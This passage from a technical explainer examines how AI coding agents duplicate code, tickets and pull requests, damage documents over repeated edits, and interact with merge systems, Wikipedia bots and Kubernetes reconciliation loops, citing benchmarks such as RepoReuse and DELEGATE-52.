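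| Library targets that its code called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that its code called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Tasks with at least one reimplementation so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The last row is cumulative, which makes it look more alarming than it is. Once a task contains one reimplementation, it stays in the count. If every turn carried the same independent risk of 13.8%, the share after five turns would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%. So the figures don't show that agents become more likely to rewrite code as a project grows, but copies would still accumulate quickly in a real repository. At the same rate, 77% of tasks would contain a copy after ten turns.

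Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the five turns, so anyone judging the agents only by test results would miss all of this.

### Not looking, and looking without using

The agents neglected library code and their own code in different ways. Once the repository contained modules they had written, they read less than half as much of the relevant library code as before, but their use of it hardly fell. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents copied library calls from their own earlier modules.

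Copying a call is quick and often works, but the agent then relies on what the function's name suggests and how an earlier session used it. The benchmark's tasks are designed to depend on conventions that a function's name and inputs don't reveal. An agent that only copies calls also won't find library functions that none of its earlier modules used.

Agents looked at their own earlier code but didn't reuse it. Every combination of model and harness read at least 98.9% of its own earlier targets, yet reuse still fell, so a better search tool wouldn't have helped.

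One example comes from the tasks on seaborn, a charting library. In the fourth turn, an agent running DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centers numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The function passed all its tests. In the fifth turn, the agent needed centered numbers again. The instructions listed the existing function, and the agent read all of its code, but then wrote the centering again from scratch in a 262-line module. The reference solution, which called the existing function, was 68 lines long. The new module passed all 10 tests but left seaborn with two separate versions of the same calculation.

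An agent can have good reasons to avoid reusing a function, and the benchmark doesn't separate these from carelessness. The seaborn function returned its results as nested lists of plain values, which a caller has to unpack before calculating anything. Agents were told not to change existing files, so they couldn't adapt a function that almost fitted. Some of the earlier functions were wrong. Depending on the combination, agents passed all of a turn's tests in only 28% to 72% of turns, and the code from failed turns stayed in the repository for later turns to build on. An agent that noticed a fault would be right to write a new function, though it would do better to report the old one too.

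Ma and colleagues also varied what the instructions told the agent about its earlier work, using Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode.

| What the instructions contain | Own functions called | Library targets read | Tasks with a reimplementation by the fifth turn | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A description of each earlier function | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
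| The full code of each earlier module | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Giving the agent descriptions of the functions more than doubled reuse, but giving it the full code didn't increase reuse. Perhaps a model that can see the code finds it easiest to write a modified version, whereas a description gives it a name to call and no code to copy. But only the note with the descriptions encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the difference. All three cases included a general instruction to reuse existing modules where sensible, which evidently had little effect by itself.

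Agents that received the descriptions opened about half as many files as agents that received nothing, and they called 50.5% of the target library functions, compared with 58.9%. They seem to have treated the list as complete. A team that gives its agents a list of existing functions should therefore include shared helpers as well as the agent's own recent work.

### Redundancy in real pull requests

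The benchmark has no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared people and agents on 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building agents. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with a similar purpose get similar numbers even if the wording differs. They then compared every new function in a pull request with the functions already in the repository, and scored the pull request by the highest similarity they found.

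The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The difference came mostly from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, which suggests that agents often write functions that partly overlap with existing ones. Both averages are low, so a typical pull request from either group probably contained no near-copy. The method also favors small pull requests, because adding more functions creates more chances of a high score. These results come from one project, crewAI, which was chosen because it had the most pull requests in the collection.

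Reviewers didn't seem to mind the redundancy in agents' code. In comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, an emotion classifier found more neutral, joyful and sad language about agents' work, and more anger and disgust about people's. Huang and colleagues conclude that the code looks plausible enough for reviewers to miss the redundancy. They may be right, but they didn't compare comments on redundant and non-redundant code. Reviewers may be less inclined to get angry at an agent. Code review comments also use technical language, which a classifier trained on general English can easily misread.

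### When a copy is the better choice

Many programmers would object that a copy can cause less trouble than a bad shared function. Suppose a shop has a function that lays out addresses for invoices, and an agent needs addresses for parcel labels. If the agent reuses the function, it has to add an option for shorter lines and another for leaving out the tax number. After a few more such requests, the function has nine options and everyone is afraid to change it. Two separate functions of ten lines each would have been easier to maintain. Merging two copies later is also usually easier than splitting up a function that half the program depends on.

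This is a good argument for copying code when the two copies don't have to change for the same reason. Invoices and parcel labels can change independently, but two functions that round prices have to follow the same rule, so a difference between them is a bug.

The argument also assumes that somebody has compared the options, but an agent that never opened the existing function can't have judged it unsuitable. Merging copies later is only easy if somebody knows that both exist. A deliberate copy should therefore have a one-line comment that names the original and explains why the agent didn't use it.

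The objection is stronger where agents read their own functions and did not reuse them. Neither study checked whether the copies later caused faults. Huang and colleagues rely for evidence of such faults on research from before coding agents, which found that developers often update one copy and forget the other.

### Duplicate pull requests

The same failure occurs between contributors when an agent submits a change that someone else has already proposed. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents and looked for the main reason for each rejection. They labeled 142 (24%) as duplicates because a maintainer had pointed to another pull request with the same work. Duplication was the second most common reason for rejection, after abandonment.

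This percentage is a share of rejected pull requests. Projects had merged 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in the collection, so duplicates of this kind would make up roughly 7% of the total. The estimate is crude because the sample covers the five products evenly, while more than half of the pull requests in the collection came from OpenAI Codex.

The label also includes cases in which nobody failed to check for existing work. Ehsani and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who closed a pull request because a later one combined several related changes, which is routine cleanup. As with the conflicting pairs described earlier, some cases may be deliberate second attempts at the same task.

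Other researchers found much lower shares. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of the same five products and 109 from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests by Claude Code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes by four products, excluding Codex.

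| Study | Rejected pull requests | Somebody else's work or another solution replaced it | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 by agents | 24% | 38% (no human reviewed it) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 by agents | 9% | 69% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 109 by people | 16% | 62% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 by agents | 12% | 64% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 by agents | 6% | 49% |

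Ehsani and Nakashima took their samples from the same collection, so the gap between 24% and 9% must come largely from how they labeled the cases. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason in over two-thirds of the agents' cases, and some of those may well be duplicates that a maintainer closed without comment.

The most useful comparison is with people, and it doesn't support the idea that agents are worse at checking for existing work. Overlap with other work accounted for a larger share of people's rejected pull requests than of agents'. The human figure rests on only 17 cases, so the difference could be chance. The share also varies widely between agent products, from 5% for GitHub Copilot to 17% for Claude Code.

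Agents' pull requests also get rejected at different rates. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all closed pull requests that were rejected in favor of other work, which is about 2.7% for people and ranges from 1.3% for Codex to 4.7% for Claude Code. These figures cover only agents from before August 2025. Some of the "human" pull requests probably had help from AI, since the label only means that nothing identified them as an agent's work.

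So agents may be no more careless than people about checking for existing pull requests. But they submit far more pull requests, and a maintainer has to read and close every duplicate, whatever share of the total duplicates make up.

### The Linux kernel's security list

Linux kernel developers ran into this problem in 2026. Around 2024, their private mailing list for security bugs received two or three reports a week, according to a comment by the kernel developer Willy Tarreau that Willison (2026) reproduced. The number then rose to about ten a week, which Tarreau attributed to worthless AI-generated reports. From the beginning of 2026, it was five to ten a day.

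By then most of the reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. It also began to receive duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same or similar tools. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) told Linux creator Linus Torvalds that by May, up to three reports of the same bug were arriving within two days.

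Two people who give the same code to the same model are likely to end up looking in the same places, whereas they would rarely find the same bug if each picked a random spot in millions of lines of code.

Torvalds called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1, in a post quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports to the right people or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month ago. The Register's *Linux security mailing list 'almost unmanageable'* also quotes him as saying that keeping such bugs on a private list made the duplication worse "because the reporters can't even see each other's reports".

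Reporters can't check a private list for duplicates before they send a bug report. They can confirm that the bug is still in the latest code and search the public mailing lists for a fix, which catches bugs that somebody has already repaired. But if somebody reported the bug yesterday and nobody has repaired it yet, only the people on the list can see that report. Even a diligent agent would search, find nothing and send a duplicate. Only the maintainers can compare the reports, so finding duplicates falls to them.

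The project could have kept the list private and let reporters ask whether a bug was already known. But anyone could then have found the unfixed bugs by asking about one function after another.

Torvalds instead proposed making public every bug found with ordinary AI tools, arguing that such bugs aren't secret anyway. Tarreau agreed that this was "only 99.9% true". Luck and the way a person guides the tool matter a lot, so someone occasionally finds a bug that nobody else will. He wanted an exception for such cases but couldn't think how to word it, since most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

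The rule the project adopted in May has no such exception. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* told reporters to treat a bug as public if they had used AI to find it, even if they had good reasons to think it wasn't. They were to mention that they had a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but not share it publicly.

Torvalds merged a more detailed version in November. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that reporters now send the fix and its description to the public lists. They send the report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public fix. Anyone who later finds the same bug can search the public lists and see that a fix is on its way.

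The public fix has another advantage. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, points out that many fixes on the public lists go through automated tests and review before anyone merges them. A fix that a reporter sends privately misses these checks and ends up on the public lists anyway.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, even if its description leaves out how to exploit the bug. The kernel developers accept this because several people tend to find such bugs on the same day, so attackers probably have them too. That reasoning is sound for a bug three people have reported, but weaker for the rare one that only a single skilled person could have found.

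It is too early to tell whether the rules reduce duplicates, and Rudra expects it to take a few more releases to see how well they work. AI-written fixes have outnumbered bug reports in BPF, one part of the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. This at least suggests that people are doing more than passing on what their tools found.

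### Why "search, then create" can fail

Even with a public list, two agents can both search properly and still create a duplicate. Suppose a company's nightly backup fails, and two agents on different teams receive the same alert.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Receives the alert | Receives the alert |
| 9:00:10 | Searches the open tickets and finds nothing | |
| 9:00:14 | | Searches the open tickets and finds nothing |
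| 9:00:40 | Creates OPS-210 | |
| 9:00:47 | | Creates OPS-211 |

Both searches gave the right answer at the time. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the second would have found the first one's ticket, so the run isn't serializable. A version check on existing tickets doesn't help, because there is no ticket yet to check.

The risk of duplicate work depends on the time g between an agent's search and the moment others can find what it created. If two agents notice the same problem at independent random moments within a period W, they create a duplicate when their searches are less than g apart. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − g/W)².

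If two agents notice the same problem at some point within the same day and a ticket takes half a minute to write, the risk of a duplicate is 0.07%. With ten agents there are 45 pairs, so the risk of at least one duplicate rises to about 3%. If two agents instead search for an existing fix, spend four hours writing one and then submit it, the risk is 31%.

Other reporters can never see reports on a private list, so the gap lasts the whole period and the formula gives 100%. A public list with a short gap is fairly safe if the agents start at random moments, but often they don't. When one alert triggers both agents, as in the table, they search within seconds of each other and a duplicate is almost certain.

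### Three ways to prevent the race

A unique constraint is a database rule that no two records may have the same value in a certain field. In the backup example, each ticket could store the alert's number in such a field. If both agents try to create a ticket for alert 5512, the database accepts the first and returns an error for the second. The database checks and writes in one step, so no other write can happen in between. The `If-None-Match: *` header described earlier works the same way for web addresses, as long as both agents choose the same address.

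The constraint needs an exact identifier that both agents will use, such as an alert number or the name of a failed test. Like the request fingerprints described earlier, it misses duplicates worded differently. It is better to allow one open ticket per failed test at a time than one ever, so that a new ticket can be opened if the test fails again next year. An agent that gets the error has to read the existing ticket rather than alter the identifier and try again.

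A unique constraint also acts late: it prevents a second ticket, but if two agents have each spent four hours on the same fix, the second one's work is already wasted. A public claim prevents this because the agent announces its task before starting. The task files in Anthropic's compiler experiment were such claims, and Git rejected the second file with the same name.

Claims also work in places with no such safeguard, such as the comments under a bug report, if the agent posts its claim first and searches afterwards:

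1. Each agent posts a comment saying that it is taking on the bug.
2. It then reads all the comments.
3. If it finds an earlier claim than its own, it withdraws.

Two agents that search for existing claims before posting their own can miss each other. If each posts its claim before searching, the one that posted second will see the other's claim, as long as new comments appear immediately. The agents can then use the order of the comments to decide which one continues. Without an agreed order, both might withdraw and leave the bug unfixed. The same method works for tickets. After creating one, the agent searches again and closes its own if an older one exists. The method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

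If an agent's session crashes or runs out of budget, the bug it claimed stays reserved while nobody works on it. Claims should therefore expire, say after two hours. An agent that needs longer has to renew its claim, and it should check that it still holds the claim before submitting its work, because another agent may have taken over. Claiming a security bug publicly is a bad idea because attackers can see where to look hours before there is a fix.

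A shared register lists what already exists and what it is for. The function descriptions in RepoReuse were a small register, and the public mailing lists now serve as one for kernel fixes. A model reading the register can match entries by meaning, so it may recognize that two differently worded entries describe the same thing. But a register alone doesn't prevent the race, since two agents can read it at the same moment and each add an entry. Somebody also has to keep it up to date, especially since agents in RepoReuse seemed to overlook whatever wasn't on the list.

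| Remedy | What it prevents | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique constraint | A second record | An exact identifier that everyone uses | Differently worded duplicates, work already done |
| Public claim | Two agents doing the same work | A visible order of claims, and an expiry time | Abandoned claims, bugs that must stay secret |
| Shared register | Overlooking work that already exists | Regular upkeep | Two agents reading it at the same moment |

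For tickets about alerts or failed tests, the constraint takes the least effort and is the most reliable choice. Claims make more sense for code changes that take hours. Within a codebase, the existing function is usually months old and no race is involved. The likelier problem is that the agent doesn't know the function exists or doesn't think to call it, which a register of shared functions addresses.

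## What happens to documents that agents edit repeatedly?

An agent can damage a document even when it works alone, sends no request twice and reads the latest version first. Suppose a manager asks an agent to change the notice period in a 200-sentence staff handbook from four weeks to six. If the agent regenerates the document, the model writes out all 200 sentences again to change one, and the new text replaces the old. If it patches the document, the model writes only the new passage, and ordinary software leaves the rest unchanged.

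If an agent regenerates a 200-sentence document to change one sentence, it may also alter the other 199, because the model has to reproduce them from its context and nothing forces it to do so exactly. It may drop a clause or turn "may" into "must". Suppose, using an invented rate, that this happens to one sentence in 10,000. Over 20 edits the model writes 4,000 sentences, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or 33%. If each edit patches only two sentences, the model writes 40 and the chance is 0.4%. At any low error rate, the risk grows with the amount of text the model writes.

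### Why patches also go wrong

Regenerating a whole file is easier for models than writing a patch. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) explains that writing out complete code resembles what models learned in training, while the usual patch formats don't. A patch also has to identify the right place to edit. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program derived search-and-replace patches from known correct edits, so no model errors were involved, but 11 of 97 patches still produced the wrong text. In all 11, the quoted passage occurred more than once and the software changed the first occurrence. Editing tools that reject ambiguous matches return an error instead of silently changing the wrong passage.

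Another kind of patch error creates duplicates. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists one among the faults that Copilot's developers check for, in which the model replaces a line and also adds the line that should come after it, which the file already contains.

A patch protects the text outside it, but a model can still make unnecessary changes inside it. *PAFT* (2026) describes a program repair that required only changing `break` to `continue`. The model also rewrote a condition and moved other statements, and the result failed its tests. Patches can also be too narrow. If an agent inserts a new section 4 in a handbook, it must also update references to the sections that follow. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long documents, therefore tracks which passages depend on each other.

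*PatchWrite* (2026) limits each edit to a few lines of a manuscript and keeps the edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. In a test with 24 manuscripts and eight kinds of fault, this method got a perfect preservation score, while rewriting whole sections scored zero. The edits were scripted, so the test shows that the safeguard works but not how often a model would need it.

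### A test for idempotent edits

Two runs are enough to test whether an agent's edit is idempotent:

1. Save the original as version A, give the agent the instruction and save the result as version B.
2. Start a new session, give the same instruction for version B and save the result as version C.
3. Compare B with C. They should be identical.
4. Compare A with B outside the passage that was supposed to change. There should be no differences there either.

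The second run needs a new session because an agent that remembers the first may reply that it has already made the change. The fourth step detects damage that the third can't. If the agent deletes an unrelated paragraph in the first run, the paragraph is missing from both B and C, so they match.

Some instructions are unsafe to repeat because of their wording. Repeating "extend the notice period by two weeks" adds another two weeks, while "set the notice period to six weeks" gives the same result each time. "Make this clearer" has no defined end point, so it is hard to predict whether a second run will change the text further.

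Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of open-ended instruction in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, telling it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping all claims and numbers intact. With the model's randomness setting at zero, every abstract reached a version that the next revision left unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average.

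At the default setting, 94% of abstracts went through at least one revision unchanged, but 44% still changed in the tenth. So at least 38% stayed the same in one revision and then changed in a later one. If the edit were idempotent, revisions after the first would change nothing. Instead, the average share of text changed in revision t + 1 roughly followed 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007, which gives 6.6% for the first revision and 3.0% for the second, and levels off at 0.7%.

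These changes were mostly harmless. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts from the zero-randomness runs, preferred the tenth revision every time, and found no change in meaning. In a shared document, though, even harmless rewording gives colleagues more to review and can make their pending edits fail a version check.

### DELEGATE-52

A document that has stopped changing may already have lost content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of different edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains real documents, five to ten editing tasks and some related documents that the model doesn't need.

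Every edit is paired with an inverse, so doing both correctly should reproduce the original document. In one accounting task, the model splits an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A program then compares the result with the original. Ten of these round trips add up to 20 edits.

The comparison is based on content rather than wording. For a recipe, the order of the ingredients doesn't matter and 0.2 kg of butter counts the same as 200 g, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers the score considerably.

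The table shows average scores out of 100 for the three best of the 19 models and two others. For the last column, Laban and colleagues gave the models tools for working with files.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | – |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
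| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only field where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and highly structured formats than with ordinary prose, so an agent's good results in a team's repository may not carry over to its handbook.

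Most round trips went almost perfectly, but a few lost ten points or more, so the damage was less gradual than the averages suggest. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs, and these failures accounted for 81% of its total loss. Because errors came in bursts, the invented rate of one slip per 10,000 sentences doesn't fit these tasks, and checking the first few edits and then trusting the agent is a poor strategy.

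Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which is harder to notice. Models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8.

### Did the tools make no difference?

Laban and colleagues tested four models with and without tools, and all four did worse with them, by 6 points on average. Simon Willison criticized the test harness in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. It had one tool that read a whole file and another that wrote a whole file, so an agent using them still regenerated the document. It lacked the commands for replacing a passage that current coding tools have, which should let a model patch a document instead.

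The agents could have made precise changes by running Python, and the better models did so more often. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and on writing files for 49%. For GPT 4.1, the shares were 10% and 75%.

Willison's objection is convincing for small edits such as changing the notice period, but weaker for the benchmark's tasks, many of which reorganize the whole document. An agent that splits a ledger by type of expense has to decide where each entry belongs, which no single replacement can do. A good harness would let the model make these decisions and have a program move the entries, so that the model never retypes an amount.

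Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* states that the researchers' harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with checks and specialized tools. The post reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, shows how much the harness can matter. It tested agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checked both the requested change and whether specified other parts of the file had survived. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document functions, 52.4% with a shell and 64.8% in Codex. Written instructions for each file type raised the Codex result only slightly, to 67.1%. The fixed functions may have been too limited for some tasks, so the difference may not come entirely from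 avoiding damage. However, the common failures did include destructive edits, such as broken formulas and structured content flattened into plain text.

DELEGATE-52 has other limits. Real users rarely ask for an edit and then its exact opposite, and they usually look at some of the results in between. You can't tell from a low score whether the model made its mistake in the original edit or while reversing it. The benchmark also has no human comparison. One Hacker News commenter argued that a person who had to retype an entire document would do even worse, which may be true, but people don't normally edit that way.

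The scores are also out of date. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released others, including GPT-5.5. Scores in the GPT family had risen from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 in 16 months, so current models probably lose less. DocOps doesn't show whether they do, because it tests single tasks rather than long series of edits. Two Word benchmarks from November 2026, *WordEval* (2026) and *WordInferBench* (2026), don't show this either, although both check whether agents preserve the rest of the document.

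### How software merges simultaneous edits

Patches have another advantage in shared documents: software can combine patches from several editors. Online editors such as Google Docs do this while people type, using operational transformation. The method adjusts each edit for the edits that arrived before it. Suppose a shopping list reads "tea, milk" and two agents change it at the same moment:

1. Agent A inserts "green " at position 0.
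2. Agent B inserts "oat " at position 5, just before "milk".
3. The server applies A's edit first, and the list becomes "green tea, milk".
4. Position 5 is now at the end of "green", so B's edit would produce "greenoat". The server adds the six characters that A inserted and applies B's edit at position 11.
5. The list reads "green tea, oat milk".

A typical conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) for text gives every character a permanent identifier, so edits don't rely on counting positions. Agent B's edit inserts "oat " after one particular space, wherever that space is now. If two agents insert text at the same point, a fixed rule decides the order. As *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) explains, the operations are commutative, meaning their order doesn't affect the result. Each editor can therefore work on a separate copy, and all copies that have received the same edits contain the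 same text. This works without a central server but requires storing more data.

The identifiers also work like idempotency keys. If the network delivers B's edit twice, each copy applies it only once. But if two agents independently replace "milk" with "cream", their insertions have different identifiers, so the CRDT keeps both and the list may end up with "creamcream".

Nor does agreement between copies mean that the text makes sense. Suppose an invitation contains two sentences that don't fit together:

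> The workshop is on Monday. Lunch at Tuesday's workshop is free.

Two agents notice the mistake at the same time. Agent A changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the first sentence, and agent B changes "Tuesday's" to "Monday's" in the second. Either edit alone would have fixed the invitation. The software merges them without difficulty, because they affect different words, and every copy now reads:

> The workshop is on Tuesday. Lunch at Monday's workshop is free.

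If the agents had taken turns, the second would have found a consistent text and left it alone. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* states more generally that when the order of actions matters, no merge can reproduce the result of taking turns.

### Agents that write into the same text

Two projects have given coding agents a workspace based on CRDTs. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in parts of the same small web program. In 600 runs, half of them with agents working one after another, the copies of the program always converged and nobody had to resolve a merge conflict by hand. Working in parallel made one task 21% faster. It made another 39% slower, partly because parallel agents wrote much more code.

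The merged code could still contain duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gave rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. The overall rate can't be lower than both of these, so the 5–10% estimate is unreliable.

Each agent claimed a part of the program by writing its name next to a task, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking whether its name was still there. This is safe only if competing claims arrive within that time. In one place Pugachev gives the median delay for updates as 50 milliseconds, and in another as under 10 milliseconds. At the longer delay, two agents could each find their own name and start on the same task.

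In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested how much the merging itself contributes. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger program, and another copy of the model rated the result from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Two agents with separate copies, where the later version of a file replaces the earlier one | 0.46 |
| One agent | 0.54 |
| Two agents in a workspace that merges edits | 0.58 |
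| The same, with instructions to coordinate | 0.59 |
| The same, with tools for claiming files and sending messages as well | 0.67 |

The first arrangement did worse than a single agent because one agent's main file silently overwrote the other's, which is called a lost update. Merging fixed this problem, but two agents then did only slightly better than one while using more computing power. The claims and messages seem to have helped more, but the fourth row is based on only seven runs, so that improvement could be due to chance.

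Cho and Lee also report that single agents gave up early, leaving little more than a stub, in 31% of runs, compared with 5% for pairs with the full set of tools. Some of this difference would appear even without coordination, because if two agents each gave up independently 31% of the time, both would give up in only about 10% of runs.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has had automated editors for over two decades and keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can see what happens when many programs edit the same text for years. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier one, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human editor reverted other people about three times. Some of these exchanges lasted for years.

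Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker disputed the conclusion later that year. They examined what the bots were doing and found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine, productive work. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the redirects that send readers to it from other titles. If the editors change the name back, another bot restores the old redirects. The second bot has reverted the first, but each did what the editors wanted at the time.

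A count of reverts can't establish that two agents are in conflict. A better test is whether anything else changed between their edits. Two bots are in conflict if one changes "color" to "colour", the other changes it back, and this continues without any new decision by an editor. Each bot is idempotent on its own, because running it twice in a row changes nothing more than running it once, so the problem appears only when they alternate. A team can test for this by running the first agent, then the second, then the first again. If the last run changes the document, the agents may have incompatible instructions.

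The English Wikipedia tries to catch such problems in advance. Someone who wants to run a bot generally has to describe its task to experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group, and usually runs a limited trial before getting approval. The bot edits from its own account so others can trace its changes, and its operator remains responsible for them. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

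This procedure suits a program that does one thing, such as updating redirects. If the code stays the same, a trial of 50 edits is good evidence of how the next thousand will go. It is weaker evidence of how a general AI agent will perform, because the agent can take on a different task with every prompt and, as DELEGATE-52 found, can make several good edits before a very bad one.

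## How do reconciliation loops manage cloud resources, and where do agents break them?

Like Wikipedia's bots, much of the software behind cloud systems restores things that somebody has changed. If a server disappears, a program starts another, and if an engineer changes a setting by hand, a program may change it back. An agent in a cloud account therefore shares the workspace with these programs as well as with people.

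### The loop

A reconciliation loop is short enough to write out in full:

```
repeat forever:
    desired = read the description of how things should be
    actual  = look at how things are now
    for each difference between desired and actual:
        take a step that reduces it
    wait a little
```

Kubernetes consists largely of such loops, called controllers. Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, a guide for people who write them, gives a simple example. A user asks for three pods, each roughly one running copy of a program. The controller lists its pods, finds none and creates three. Later the user deletes one. The controller lists the pods again, finds two and creates another.

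Many controllers create pods in the same cluster, so each has to count only its own. According to Kubernetes' *Controllers*, labels on the pods make this possible. Without labels, the controller for one-off jobs might delete the pods that serve a website.

In *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, a 2016 article on Google's systems for running software across many machines, Burns and colleagues explain that a controller can resume its work after a crash because it acts on what it observes rather than on a list of completed steps. In the canary case described earlier, a loop that checked every service for the faulty image would have repaired the canary in its next round.

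Agents can mistake an accepted request for a completed one, because Kubernetes reports success as soon as it has stored the new desired state, before any controller has acted on it. If the container image doesn't exist, for example, the error appears only later, in the status the controller writes back. An agent that has asked for three pods therefore has to read the status before reporting that they are running.

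### Why present state is a better guide than events

Suppose a user scales a website from one copy to five and then down to two, an example from Hacker Noon. A program that reacts to events receives "add four" and then "remove three". If the second message gets lost, five copies keep running. If it arrives twice, none are left. Even when both messages arrive once, the second may come when only three copies have started, and the program stops all three. (The site recovers if the other two copies still start, but it is down until then.)

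A reconciliation loop reads the desired number of copies, say two, counts the copies that exist and corrects the difference. A lost message only delays the correction until the next round, and a repeated message has no effect. Engineers call this loop level-triggered, and they call a program that acts on each message edge-triggered. The terms come from electronics, where a circuit can respond either to the level of a signal or to the moment it changes.

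The loop also skips outdated instructions. If a user starts rolling out a new version and corrects its memory limit a minute later, the controller immediately abandons the first rollout. An edge-triggered program might finish the first rollout before starting the second.

Reacting to events is faster, though, and counting everything every second would take a lot of requests. Most systems therefore do both. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents, runs them as Kubernetes jobs. It watches for events to detect quickly when a job ends, and periodically lists all its jobs to catch any events it missed. The *Design Principles* of Krake, a system modelled on Kubernetes, permit events only as an optimization and require Krake to work correctly however many updates it has missed.

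A loop can still create duplicates. If a new pod takes a few seconds to appear in the list, a simple controller may count too early and create another. The next round then finds the extra pod and deletes it. That is fine for web servers, but a loop can't take back an extra email, so actions that can't be undone still need idempotency keys.

### Convergence

This way of managing computers is older than the cloud. Mark Burgess's Cfengine, a tool for maintaining large numbers of machines, dates from 1993. Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, defines an operation O as convergent if it satisfies two equations, where q is any state and q₀ is the desired one:

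O(q) = q₀ and O(q₀) = q₀

Idempotence requires only that O(O(q)) = O(q). "Set replicas to 7" is idempotent, but if the desired number is 3, it moves the system to the wrong state and every repeat keeps it there. A convergent operation brings the system to the right state from any starting point, although Burgess notes that a complex one may need several runs.

In *Testable System Administration*, Burgess compares this to a GPS. The driver enters the destination rather than the start, because a closed road may force the device to recompute the route. In one example, the module list in a web server's long configuration file must include PHP and must not include a module with a security hole. Cfengine checks for those two things and leaves everything else in the file alone, so the administrator doesn't need to know who manages the rest.

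Some common commands don't converge. Cfengine's *Convergence and Forced Operations* gives the example of stopping a program and starting it again, which interrupts the service at every run even if nothing is wrong. The remedy is to add a condition, such as restarting the program only when something it depends on has changed. An agent that includes a restart in an hourly maintenance script should add such a condition, or the script will cause a short outage every hour.

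### Terraform's plan, apply and state file

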